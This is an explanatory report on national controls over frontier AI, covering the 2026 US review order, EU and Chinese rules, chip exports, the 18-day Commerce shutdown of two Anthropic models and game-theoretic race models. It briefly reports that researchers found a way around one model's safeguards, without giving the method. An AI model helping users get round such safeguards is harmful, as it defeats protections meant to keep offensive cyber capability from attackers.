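# How national controls on frontier AI affect the states that adopt them and their rivals

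## What national controls on frontier AI are, and whom they bind

A national control on frontier AI is a rule or order by which a state limits the development or release of the most capable AI models, or access to them. Frontier models are those at or near the highest general capability reached so far, so the category changes as new models launch. Few companies build them. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as clearly ahead, and names Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft in the United States and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China as other developers.

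Interest in such controls rose in April 2026, when Anthropic released its model Claude Mythos only to vetted partners because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to the trade magazine R&D World (2026), roughly 50 partners used Mythos to find more than 10,000 serious flaws that the software's makers had not known about. Such a tool helps attackers as readily as defenders, so a government has reason to keep it out of general use and to worry about a foreign competitor that builds one and accepts no such limits.

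A state that restricts its strongest AI systems while a rival does not may become safer, fall behind, or both. The complying state is the one whose developers and users obey the control, and a rival state is a competitor whose developers the control does not bind. If the complying state is ahead, its lead is the time a follower would need to match its present capability. How much of that lead the state loses depends a good deal on what the control stops.

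### Development, release and access controls

A release control delays or blocks the launch of a finished model. The main American example is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Under the order, developers may give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before outside partners get it. The developer earns nothing from the model during that period, but its engineers can keep training the next one and can use the model under review to help them.

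A 30-day delay still costs more in sales than its length suggests. R&D World cites a tracker that put the median gap between a leading laboratory's frontier releases at 49 days in 2026, down from about 170 in 2023. If every launch slipped by the full 30 days, customers would always be about three-fifths of a model generation behind what the laboratory had in-house. But the delays would not add up, because training would continue during each one, so the tenth launch would be 30 days late, just like the first.

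Development controls delay or limit the training of a model, or its use in building the next one, and these delays can compound. The example closest to practice is a waiting period. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that included a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build their successors. He recommended that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, published in The Straits Times on 30 November, reported that Anthropic itself had adopted a 14-day wait. So far, the waiting period exists only as a proposal and as one company's voluntary promise, which Anthropic can change at any time.

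Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the effect of such a wait using a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. They consider this a small delay, and attribute it to research continuing with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. In both runs, however, the delay is more than twice as long as the wait, presumably because the wait recurs with each new model. The exact figures depend on one contested model of how AI would speed up its own development. It seems safer to conclude that a day of development control slows progress more than a day of release control.

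Access controls limit who may use a model, by nationality, location, employer or purpose. A nationality rule can remove users overnight, as happened in June 2026 when the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. The developer loses the revenue from those users, who lose whatever they had built on the model. US export law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign person as an export, even inside the United States. A foreign person is broadly anyone who is not a US citizen, permanent resident or protected refugee. According to the legal commentary site Mondaq (2026), American members of multinational teams may therefore have a tool that they cannot lawfully share with foreign colleagues in the same office.

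These controls need not restrict the state's own use of frontier AI. Three days after the June order, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which directs defence and intelligence agencies to adopt frontier AI quickly. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes "rapid onboarding of the most advanced AI models from multiple vendors". A release control can therefore keep a model off the market while soldiers and analysts use it. But if a laboratory delays training its next model, the military also gets that model later. Any assessment of whether controls weaken a state against its rivals must therefore separate commercial position from military capability, since a release control may do considerable commercial harm with almost no loss of military capability.

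### The rules in force in December 2026

**United States.** Under the June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), agencies first develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models score high enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers of covered models may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the models to "other trusted partners", and may help the government choose those partners. Because this first release is limited, the general public may wait longer than 30 days. One clause bars reading the order as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. An earlier draft would have required 90 days of testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI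 executive order*.

The order left the details to a framework, which the White House completed in early August and decided not to publish. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see it. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), several people briefed on White House meetings described a covered model as closed-source, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. They knew of no clear definition of "state-of-the-art". The framework does not cover open models.

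Secrecy makes the burden of the American control hard for outsiders to measure. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, writes that developers and members of Congress cannot find out what makes a model covered, when the 30-day clock starts, on what grounds officials may extend it, or what happens when it runs out. About 100 organisations had early access to restricted models when she wrote, and the government had published no criteria for choosing them. She accepts that some of the technical detail should stay classified, but points out that older export rules gave public thresholds for decades (key lengths for encryption, performance figures for computing hardware) while the government's own methods of assessment stayed secret. Test results have also become scarcer, because the small Commerce Department centre that assesses new models has stopped publishing its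 research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

The arrangement is formally voluntary, and De Mooy notes that an executive order cannot create new duties for companies without a statute behind it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part. Others think few will dare to decline. OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a small group of partners and said it did so at the government's request. The administration cleared a broad launch about two weeks later. The Center for American Progress, on the left, calls this licensing in all but name. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from a think tank friendlier to the technology industry, reaches the same conclusion. Both point to the order against Anthropic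 as the implicit threat.

They are probably right about the pressure, but neither describes a developer that declined the review and launched anyway, which would be a proper test. For competition between states, whether the review is legally required matters less than what developers do, because a request from officials can delay a launch as much as a statute can.

Federal export-control law is binding, and the Commerce Department can apply it to a single company by letter, without a general rule. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page text that six companies signed in September, is voluntary and covers internal controls and outside audits (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). Congress had bills but had not enacted any of them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a redraft of one, the FRONTIER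 Act, that might add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement.

**US states.** California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027. Both laws are binding, but they mainly require disclosure, and a developer that complies can launch a model when it chooses.

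**European Union.** The EU's AI Act legally binds any company that places a model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Duties for providers of general-purpose models began in August 2025. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce them by demanding information, evaluating models, requiring providers to restrict or withdraw them, and imposing fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The Act excludes systems used purely for military, defence or national security purposes, so here too such use by states is exempt.

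The EU sets its threshold by the amount of computation used in training, so a developer can work out before training starts whether a model will cross it. The US rules depend instead on what the finished model can do, and the threshold is secret. De Mooy doubts that computing power is a good measure of danger, because better algorithms get more out of the same computation and cheap further training can add abilities after the computation has been counted. She would use it only to decide which models deserve a closer look.

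**China.** The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, are also binding. Providers whose public services could shape opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. The measures are a release control in form, but they mainly regulate content, data and public order. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, not to research, internal use or services offered only abroad. A Chinese laboratory can therefore train a stronger model and use it internally without meeting these rules, much as an American one can under the June order.

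### Open weights, distillation and chips

Three features of the technology decide how far a control reaches in practice. One is that some models are open-weight, meaning that the developer publishes the trained parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that determine how the model responds. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model, retrain it or remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot take it back. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) show that each component of an AI system can be more or less open, with its own trade-offs for policy. For national controls the weights matter most, because a review before launch is a government's last chance to stop them from spreading, and a nationality rule cannot control who uses a file that people have already downloaded. Yet the American framework leaves open models out. In the week Trump signed the order, R&D World judged that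 cheap open-weight models were below its trigger for cyber capability for the time being. But the framework's later definition, as Axios reported it, covers only closed-source models, so an open model would escape review even if it met the trigger.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The weaker developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to reproduce the answers. The developer doesn't need to steal the stronger model's weights, because it can buy access as an ordinary customer or get it through intermediaries. Release and access controls may therefore slow a rival as well as the complying state's own customers, since outsiders can't distill a model they can't query. Memorandum 11 treats distillation as a security matter and calls for protection against Chinese use of it, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military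 to adopt AI faster*.

Chip export controls restrict the rival's supply of chips without restricting the state's own models. Training a frontier model takes very large numbers of specialised processors, most of them American-designed, and the United States requires a licence to sell the best of them to China. It has wavered on this policy. Lau and colleagues recount that in December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, and that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later halted its H200 shipments to China. In November the department issued an interim rule on a loophole through which Chinese developers rented restricted chips in data centres abroad. If the controls hold, they slow the rival's training, so the state can accept a longer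 delay at home.

### Leaders, followers and customers

The same control affects a state differently depending on whether it leads or follows in frontier AI. A delay may shrink the lead the United States now holds, but as leader it also sets the terms on which everyone else gets the strongest models. China, the main follower, would lose less by pausing commercial launches than by pausing training, which would widen the gap it is trying to close. A follower that restricts itself also has no assurance that the leader will wait.

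Most states are customers for frontier models and build none themselves. The Center for American Progress names no European or Indian company among the developers. A customer state can still impose controls, as the EU has, and the size of its market gives foreign developers a reason to comply. It has no lead to lose, but it risks getting foreign models late or not at all. It is also subject to other governments' controls. Mondaq warns companies outside the United States that they may lose American tools they depend on after an abrupt change of policy, and a customer state has few ways to prepare for rules that are unpublished. The American framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) lists as unresolved whether it forbids developers to share their models with foreign governments.

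## The June 2026 US order that shut off two models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use its two newest models. By the end of that night no customer, American or foreign, could use them. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes this as the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model. The order is also the clearest example so far of a strict access control in operation, because its start and end dates are known.

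### From release to restoration

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use, and its safeguards blocked cybersecurity requests and routed them to an older model, Opus 4.8, as Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. A person close to the company told Reuters that government officials had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

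Within three days, the government learned that researchers at Amazon had reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Officials contacted Anthropic on Friday 12 June, but accounts differ on what followed. An administration official told Axios that the government first tried and failed to get the company to pause the release. According to a source close to Anthropic in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, officials gave no details in the first call and only asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

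The formal order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). It required Anthropic to apply for an individual licence before supplying either model to "any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person, wherever that person was. The requirement had no end date, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for breaking it. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone that night but kept its older models running.

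Negotiations began at once, and senior technical staff from Anthropic met Commerce Department officials on 15 June, a day after more than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter against the restrictions. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which loosened the rules for Mythos 5 only. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the exemption covered organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

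He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that, in return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department can reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its promises. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, said the company was still coordinating with the government on which further partners would get Mythos 5. So the government kept some say over access after the licence requirement ended.

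| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The general public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June, evening | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Approved US organisations with their foreign staff, and Anthropic's foreign staff |
| 30 June | No customers, though the controls had ended | Approved organisations, with no licence now required for others |
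| 1 July | Users worldwide, on Anthropic's own services first | Access back, with talks on further partners |

Sources give the length of the episode as 18 or 19 days. The controls were in force for 18 days, from 12 to 30 June, the dates recorded in Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access*. Users of Fable 5 were without it for 19 days, because Anthropic restored the model on 1 July. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* also gives 19 days but counts only to 30 June, which is correct if 12 and 30 June both count as full days.

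### Why a rule about foreigners cut off Americans

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which govern what US companies may send abroad. BIS usually controls a technology by publishing a rule, often after a period for public comment. It can act faster by sending a single company a confidential "is informed" letter, which immediately requires the company to have a licence for a particular kind of export. BIS had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that these letters often precede a broader public rule, but describes the breadth of the June 2026 letter as unprecedented.

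Few people need to approve such a letter. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one, S&P Global (2026) reported. By contrast, the State, Defense and Energy departments review companies' applications for export licences.

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One is a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The other is a clause in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that clause before. In a letter of 18 June, four members of the House asked whether Commerce had followed the act's interagency and public notice process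 for identifying such technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

The order also applied to foreign users inside the United States, because sharing controlled technology with a foreign person there counts as a "deemed export" to their most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Showing controlled source code to an Indian engineer in San Francisco, for example, is an export to India. Lutnick's letter expressly covered deemed exports, so Anthropic needed a licence for foreign users in Texas as well as in Toronto.

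To comply and still serve Americans, Anthropic would have had to know the nationality of everyone sending a prompt. It wrote that it had no reliable way to verify this in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because an address shows where a user is but not their citizenship. Knowing which company was paying would not have helped either, since an American firm may employ foreign staff. Greenberg Traurig adds that many requests reach a model through internal tools or automated agents that customers have built, so the developer may never deal directly with the person using them. With the order already in force and criminal penalties possible, Anthropic chose to cut off everyone. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that Commerce had not asked for a general shutdown.

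The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, including those in its American offices. Rozenshtein (2026) warned in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that barring such staff could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. The foreign employees waited two weeks for permission to use Mythos 5, and the second letter left the licence requirement for Fable 5 in place.

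A similar order in the future might cut off fewer users. During the shutdown, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to state that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, according to Mondaq. If it builds a working system to check that data, it could keep serving Americans under such an order, though foreign customers and staff would still lose access.

### The government's reason and Anthropic's answer

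In the letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models, but he gave no evidence for it. Officials gave the press a more immediate reason, saying that a trusted company had reported the way around Fable 5's safeguards and that Anthropic had not taken it seriously enough. A senior official accused Anthropic of "recklessness". David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and had turned to export controls only when Anthropic refused. Another official told Axios that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks.

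Anthropic, which had received only verbal evidence from the government, answered that the weakness was narrow and gave users nothing they could not get from other public models. People close to the company denied that it had refused to fix anything and told Fox Business that its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. Anthropic also argued that no developer could meet the order's implied standard, since perfect resistance to such workarounds did not appear possible, and that applying the standard across the industry would halt almost all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in statute and based on technical facts.

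Outsiders can't settle this dispute, because Anthropic had a large commercial interest in playing down the weakness and the government published no assessment of it. Kessler testified that the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, as the body that makes such assessments. But according to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the government acted against safeguards that its own testers thought well of, though CAISI may have judged the reported weakness separately and less favourably.

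The order led to a stronger safeguard. Anthropic trained a new classifier (a small model that screens requests and answers) and wrote that it stopped the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic might have built the same classifier while Fable 5 stayed on sale, so the safety gained from the shutdown may have been small. That gain depends mostly on how dangerous the weakness was during the weeks it took to fix, which is the point in dispute.

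### The gated launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI began a limited launch of GPT-5.6 on the same day as Lutnick's second letter. The series had three models, and the strongest, Sol, had improved most in cybersecurity. No export order applied to it. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities before the launch.

Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI submitted customers' names to officials, who gave feedback on them. The Next Web (2026) called it the first American frontier launch under a government-managed access list, with officials approving customers one at a time. OpenAI described its participation as voluntary but did not want the procedure to become the "long-term default", arguing that it kept the best tools from the users, security teams and foreign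 partners who needed them.

Both companies ended up with a list of approved users, but Anthropic's customers were harmed much more. They lost a model they were already using, whereas nobody had yet built anything on GPT-5.6 and OpenAI's earlier models remained available. A government that wants to limit access will therefore probably disrupt much less if it acts before launch, even when the delay is just as long.

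An exchange at the July hearing also linked the two cases. A congressman asked how the government could get the next laboratory to come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the June executive order. Critics see this threat behind the voluntary review, and his answer made it explicit.

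### How poorly models fit export law

Export law assumes that something leaves the country or passes to a foreigner, but it is unclear what is exported when a model is hosted. Reddie (2026) notes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the model's weights stay in the United States while people everywhere use its capabilities through cloud services. Rozenshtein considers whether the controlled item could be the weights, the model's outputs or access to the running model.

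The weights fit the export rules best, because they are a file that a company could send abroad. But ordinary users never receive them, so a control on weights alone would affect hardly anyone except Anthropic's foreign staff. Some outputs might count as technology, which the regulations define as information needed to develop or use a controlled item. For example, an answer that helped someone build a controlled hacking tool could meet that definition. However, Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* observes that Lutnick's letter named the two models themselves and did not mention outputs.

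The department's own record makes it harder to argue that giving someone access to a model is an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 in which BIS said that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Those opinions were still on its website when the order was issued. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought it lacked that power. BIS also explained in a 2016 rule that technology is not released merely because someone could access it. Fable 5's users see its answers, but never its weights, architecture or source code.

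The government's best reply is probably that distillation lets a rival get part of the technology through access alone. The *Harvard Law Review* essay expects Commerce to make this argument and answers it by comparing models to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from its object code, the version that a computer runs, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code. The essay argues that the possibility of distillation likewise should not make access to a model a controlled release.

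This seems a good argument about the regulations as written, but it doesn't show that access is harmless. Anthropic itself has repeatedly accused foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek of extracting its models' abilities through such access. Congress could reasonably decide that remote access needs controls even if current law doesn't provide them.

The order's breadth raises a separate objection. The military intelligence rule concerns particular countries, but Lutnick used it to require a licence for every foreign person. Mayer Brown accept that public evidence points to some risk from foreign intelligence services, but find no precedent for a worldwide requirement on those grounds. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, so the courts may never decide the question.

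*Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* (Sherman, 2026) argues that export controls on software and data have historically done far worse than those on physical goods. That history may be a poor guide to hosted models. People can pass on a copy of a program, but Anthropic's customers had no copy of the models, and the company could end their access from its own side. This made the order easy to enforce, even though hosted models are the kind that fit the law least well.

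Legal doubt did not delay the control either. Rozenshtein thought the authority at least plausible, and Anthropic complied within hours and negotiated instead of suing. A government can apparently use a contested power to great effect for a few weeks, which may be all it wants. But developers and customers can't tell when it will use that power again. Mayer Brown suggests BIS could reduce this uncertainty by publishing a control with technical thresholds, in a category the regulations already provide for new technologies.

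### What eighteen days can and cannot measure

The evidence is strongest on the order's speed and reach, and it shows that a state imposing this kind of control can hurt its own users and its partners within a day. Anthropic had at most a few hours' notice, counting from the first call on the day of the order, and its customers had none. American companies lost access along with foreign ones, as did the vetted defenders using Mythos 5. Axios reported that the loss had weakened allies' cyber capabilities, and some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch".

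Whether Anthropic permanently lost business is much harder to determine. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days when the order came, too short a time to establish a normal level of sales. Customers could switch to Opus 4.8 without leaving Anthropic, and for the last few days of the shutdown Anthropic's main American competitor was also restricting its newest model. Even an accurate count of the customers who left in June would be little help in predicting the effects of a ban that lasted six months, or of one that customers expected to recur.

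The effect on a rival's training is harder still to judge. The order left Chinese laboratories with the same chips, staff and data. It closed off a source of answers for distillation, but only for 18 days, and any laboratory that had been collecting them could have turned to other American models. Anthropic could keep training new models throughout. The order may have slowed that work by keeping foreign researchers away from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but Anthropic did not say in either of its two public statements how many people this affected or what they were working on.

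## How a race between states changes the safety each can afford

Eighteen days was too short a time to show how a rival responds when a state restrains its own developers. Researchers have mostly studied that question with formal models, in which each competitor chooses how much safety to accept given what the others are likely to do. They most often describe a race to the bottom, in which one side cuts its precautions to stay ahead, the other does the same, and both run risks that neither wanted. But a leader does not always have to cut its precautions too, and the models help show how strict a rule it can maintain alone.

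### The model in "Racing to the Precipice"

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) set out the model that much of the later work extends or disputes. Several teams, which could be companies or states, compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The other teams' precautions don't affect the outcome, because those teams never finish building their AI.

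A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Now suppose there are two states, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by a gap Δ that is smaller than e. If the leader holds safety at s, the follower can overtake only by setting its own safety just below s − Δ. It would then win, with an expected value of about s − Δ. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability s and the follower values that success at 1 − e, so it expects s(1 − e). Overtaking pays when

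s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader can therefore maintain safety only up to Δ/e, the capability gap divided by the enmity, before the follower finds it worthwhile to cut corners and pass it. If the gap is at least as large as the enmity, the leader can maintain total safety. Halving the enmity raises this limit as much as doubling the gap. Because Δ measures capability, a lead in months can't be put directly into the formula.

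### A safety law on one state and on both

The following example is this report's own calculation from these rules, not one from the paper. Suppose the gap is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5. With no law, the leader can hold safety at 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and the risk of disaster is 0.6.

| Law | Who wins | Winner's safety | Disaster risk | Value to the leader | Value to the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Leader | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
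| 0.5 on the leader alone | Rival | Just under 0.3 | About 0.7 | About 0.15 | About 0.30 |
| 0.7 on the leader alone | Rival | Just under 0.5 | About 0.5 | About 0.25 | About 0.50 |
| 0.7 on both | Leader | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.35 |

In this example, a law that requires a safety level of 0.5 from the leader alone makes the world less safe, because the rival now wins with a lower level than the leader would have chosen without a law. A stricter law of 0.7 reduces the risk. The rival still needs to undercut the leader by only 0.2, so it can win with a safety level of 0.5, which is higher than the leader would have chosen without a law. One-sided laws between 0.4 and 0.6 raise the risk, while stricter ones lower it but still let the rival win.

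A law that binds only one state can leave that state worse off even when it makes everyone safer. If the law fixes the leader's safety at 0.7, the risk of disaster falls from 0.6 to 0.5, but the leader would still prefer no law because it minds losing the race. Both states do better if the same standard binds them both than if there is no law. If 0.7 were a minimum rather than a fixed level, the leader could raise its own safety to just under 0.9 and stay ahead, since the rival could not legally go below 0.7. But the rival does best when the law binds only the leader, so it has a reason to avoid any agreement that binds both.

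Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds a similar difference between one-sided and common rules in a model of three competing laboratories. Each puts half its computing power into making its AI more capable, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. If one laboratory cuts that share to almost nothing, the other two reduce theirs as well, but only to 35 per cent, and the risk falls to 57 per cent. A common rule holding all three to the same low share would reduce the risk to 6 per cent. Gan took the 75 per cent from an illustrative scenario, so these figures are not forecasts. Still, one laboratory's restraint does not lead its rivals to speed up in this model.

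### What each side knows about the other

Armstrong and colleagues concluded, unexpectedly, that the race becomes more dangerous the more the teams know about capabilities. For two teams with enmity of 0.5 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, their formulas give no risk of disaster when nobody knows any team's capability, including its own. The risk is about 56 per cent when each team knows only its own capability, but 42 per cent when all capabilities are public. A team that knows it is in a close race can see that a small cut in safety might win it, so it has more to gain from that cut than a team that knows no one's capability.

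That result concerns only one kind of information, though it seems to count against transparency between rival states. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study another kind, which is whether a rival has stopped. In their model, two firms keep developing until each decides to stop for good, and further development by either could cause a disaster that ruins both. If the risk is high enough that each would stop if the other did, the outcome depends on how quickly each learns that the other has stopped. If they learn immediately, neither develops the technology beyond a definite point, because the firm that stops first knows its rival will see this and stop too. If they learn too slowly, both may keep going until disaster is certain.

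Faster monitoring isn't always better in this model. When the firms have only moderate trust in each other's rationality, a modest improvement can tempt each one to wait for proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops early. A larger improvement removes this problem. With very little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. The paper suggests that the model may also apply to competition between the United States and China.

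*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a second model, in which firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time while safety knowledge advances steadily. If a firm's new capabilities stay hidden until it deploys them, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes a shared slowdown harder to sustain. A release control such as a 30-day review keeps a finished model out of public view for longer while development continues, so it could make a rival less certain how far ahead the leader is. A one-month delay probably adds little to that uncertainty, but a much longer one might add more.

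### Whether safety always costs speed

In the original model, each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit. Real precautions vary in how much they slow development. Holding back a finished model for outside testing delays its release, while research into making a model follow instructions reliably may produce a better product. If each unit of safety reduces speed by only k units, the same reasoning gives the leader a maximum safety level of Δ/(ke). In the worked example, halving k would raise that maximum from 0.4 to 0.8. This extension is also the author's own calculation. A state can therefore maintain more safety without lengthening its lead if it reduces how much its precautions slow it down.

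Nobody knows how often safety research improves capability enough to make up for the resources it uses. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) treats these gains as one of several unknowns a regulator would have to allow for, along with how productive safety research is and how well its findings apply to stronger models.

Competitors may also offset part of the benefit of better safety research by racing harder. In Gan's model of three laboratories, making safety research 25 per cent more productive would cut the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 63 per cent if the laboratories kept their pace. Because they speed up in response, the risk falls only to 66 per cent. Across the larger improvements he tries, the extra speed cancels 26 to 34 per cent of the gain. States might well react the same way if each values arriving first, though Gan does not test this.

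Another group of models drops the assumption that competitors calculate their best move. In evolutionary game theory, players copy strategies that have worked for others, so successful strategies spread. Han and colleagues applied this approach to AI in *To regulate or not* (2019). In their model, safe developers spend resources on precautions and move at normal speed, while unsafe ones skip the precautions and move faster but risk a disaster of their own. *Evolutionary game theory* (2023) describes three regions of outcomes, which depend on the danger and on how much speed the shortcuts add. In one region, safe development is best for everyone, and in another, the faster approach is best for everyone. In both, the better approach spreads without regulation. Regulation is needed only in the region between them, where safe development would be better for everyone but unsafe development spreads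 instead.

Penalising all unsafe development reduces it in that middle region but also blocks useful innovation where the risk was worth taking. According to *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), penalising only developers that break a voluntary promise to be safe reduces unsafe behaviour without blocking that innovation. This supports holding developers to their commitments, but it applies poorly to two rival states. A state that expects to cut corners on safety could decline to promise anything, and there is no large population of states through which successful strategies can spread.

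*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides some evidence of how people behave in such races. Participants played in pairs, choosing repeatedly between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half steps. Unsafe moves paid more immediately but raised the player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. The researchers had predicted that people facing a 90 per cent maximum would play more safely than those facing 60 per cent, but they found no significant difference. People's general attitude to risk did not predict their choices either.

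An opponent's unsafe move in the previous round did predict unsafe play. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks than those ahead, though the statistical support for this was weaker. Both findings come from exploratory analysis done after the planned tests had failed. Individuals in a short game are also a poor stand-in for governments, which have advisers, laws and much more to lose. Still, the results suggest that a follower may react more to what the leader visibly does than to the size of the danger.

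### One winner and one shared disaster

The assumption of a single winner makes losing as bad as possible. In practice, several developers sell frontier models at once, and a state that comes second may still gain from the technology. A lower value of e in the original model can partly account for this. It is harder to estimate how decisive first place would be. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) defines the racing view as putting speed first, which means a state avoids rules that slow its own developers and tries to slow its competitors. That policy looks much better if the winner gains lasting military supremacy than if the runner-up has a similar system a few months later.

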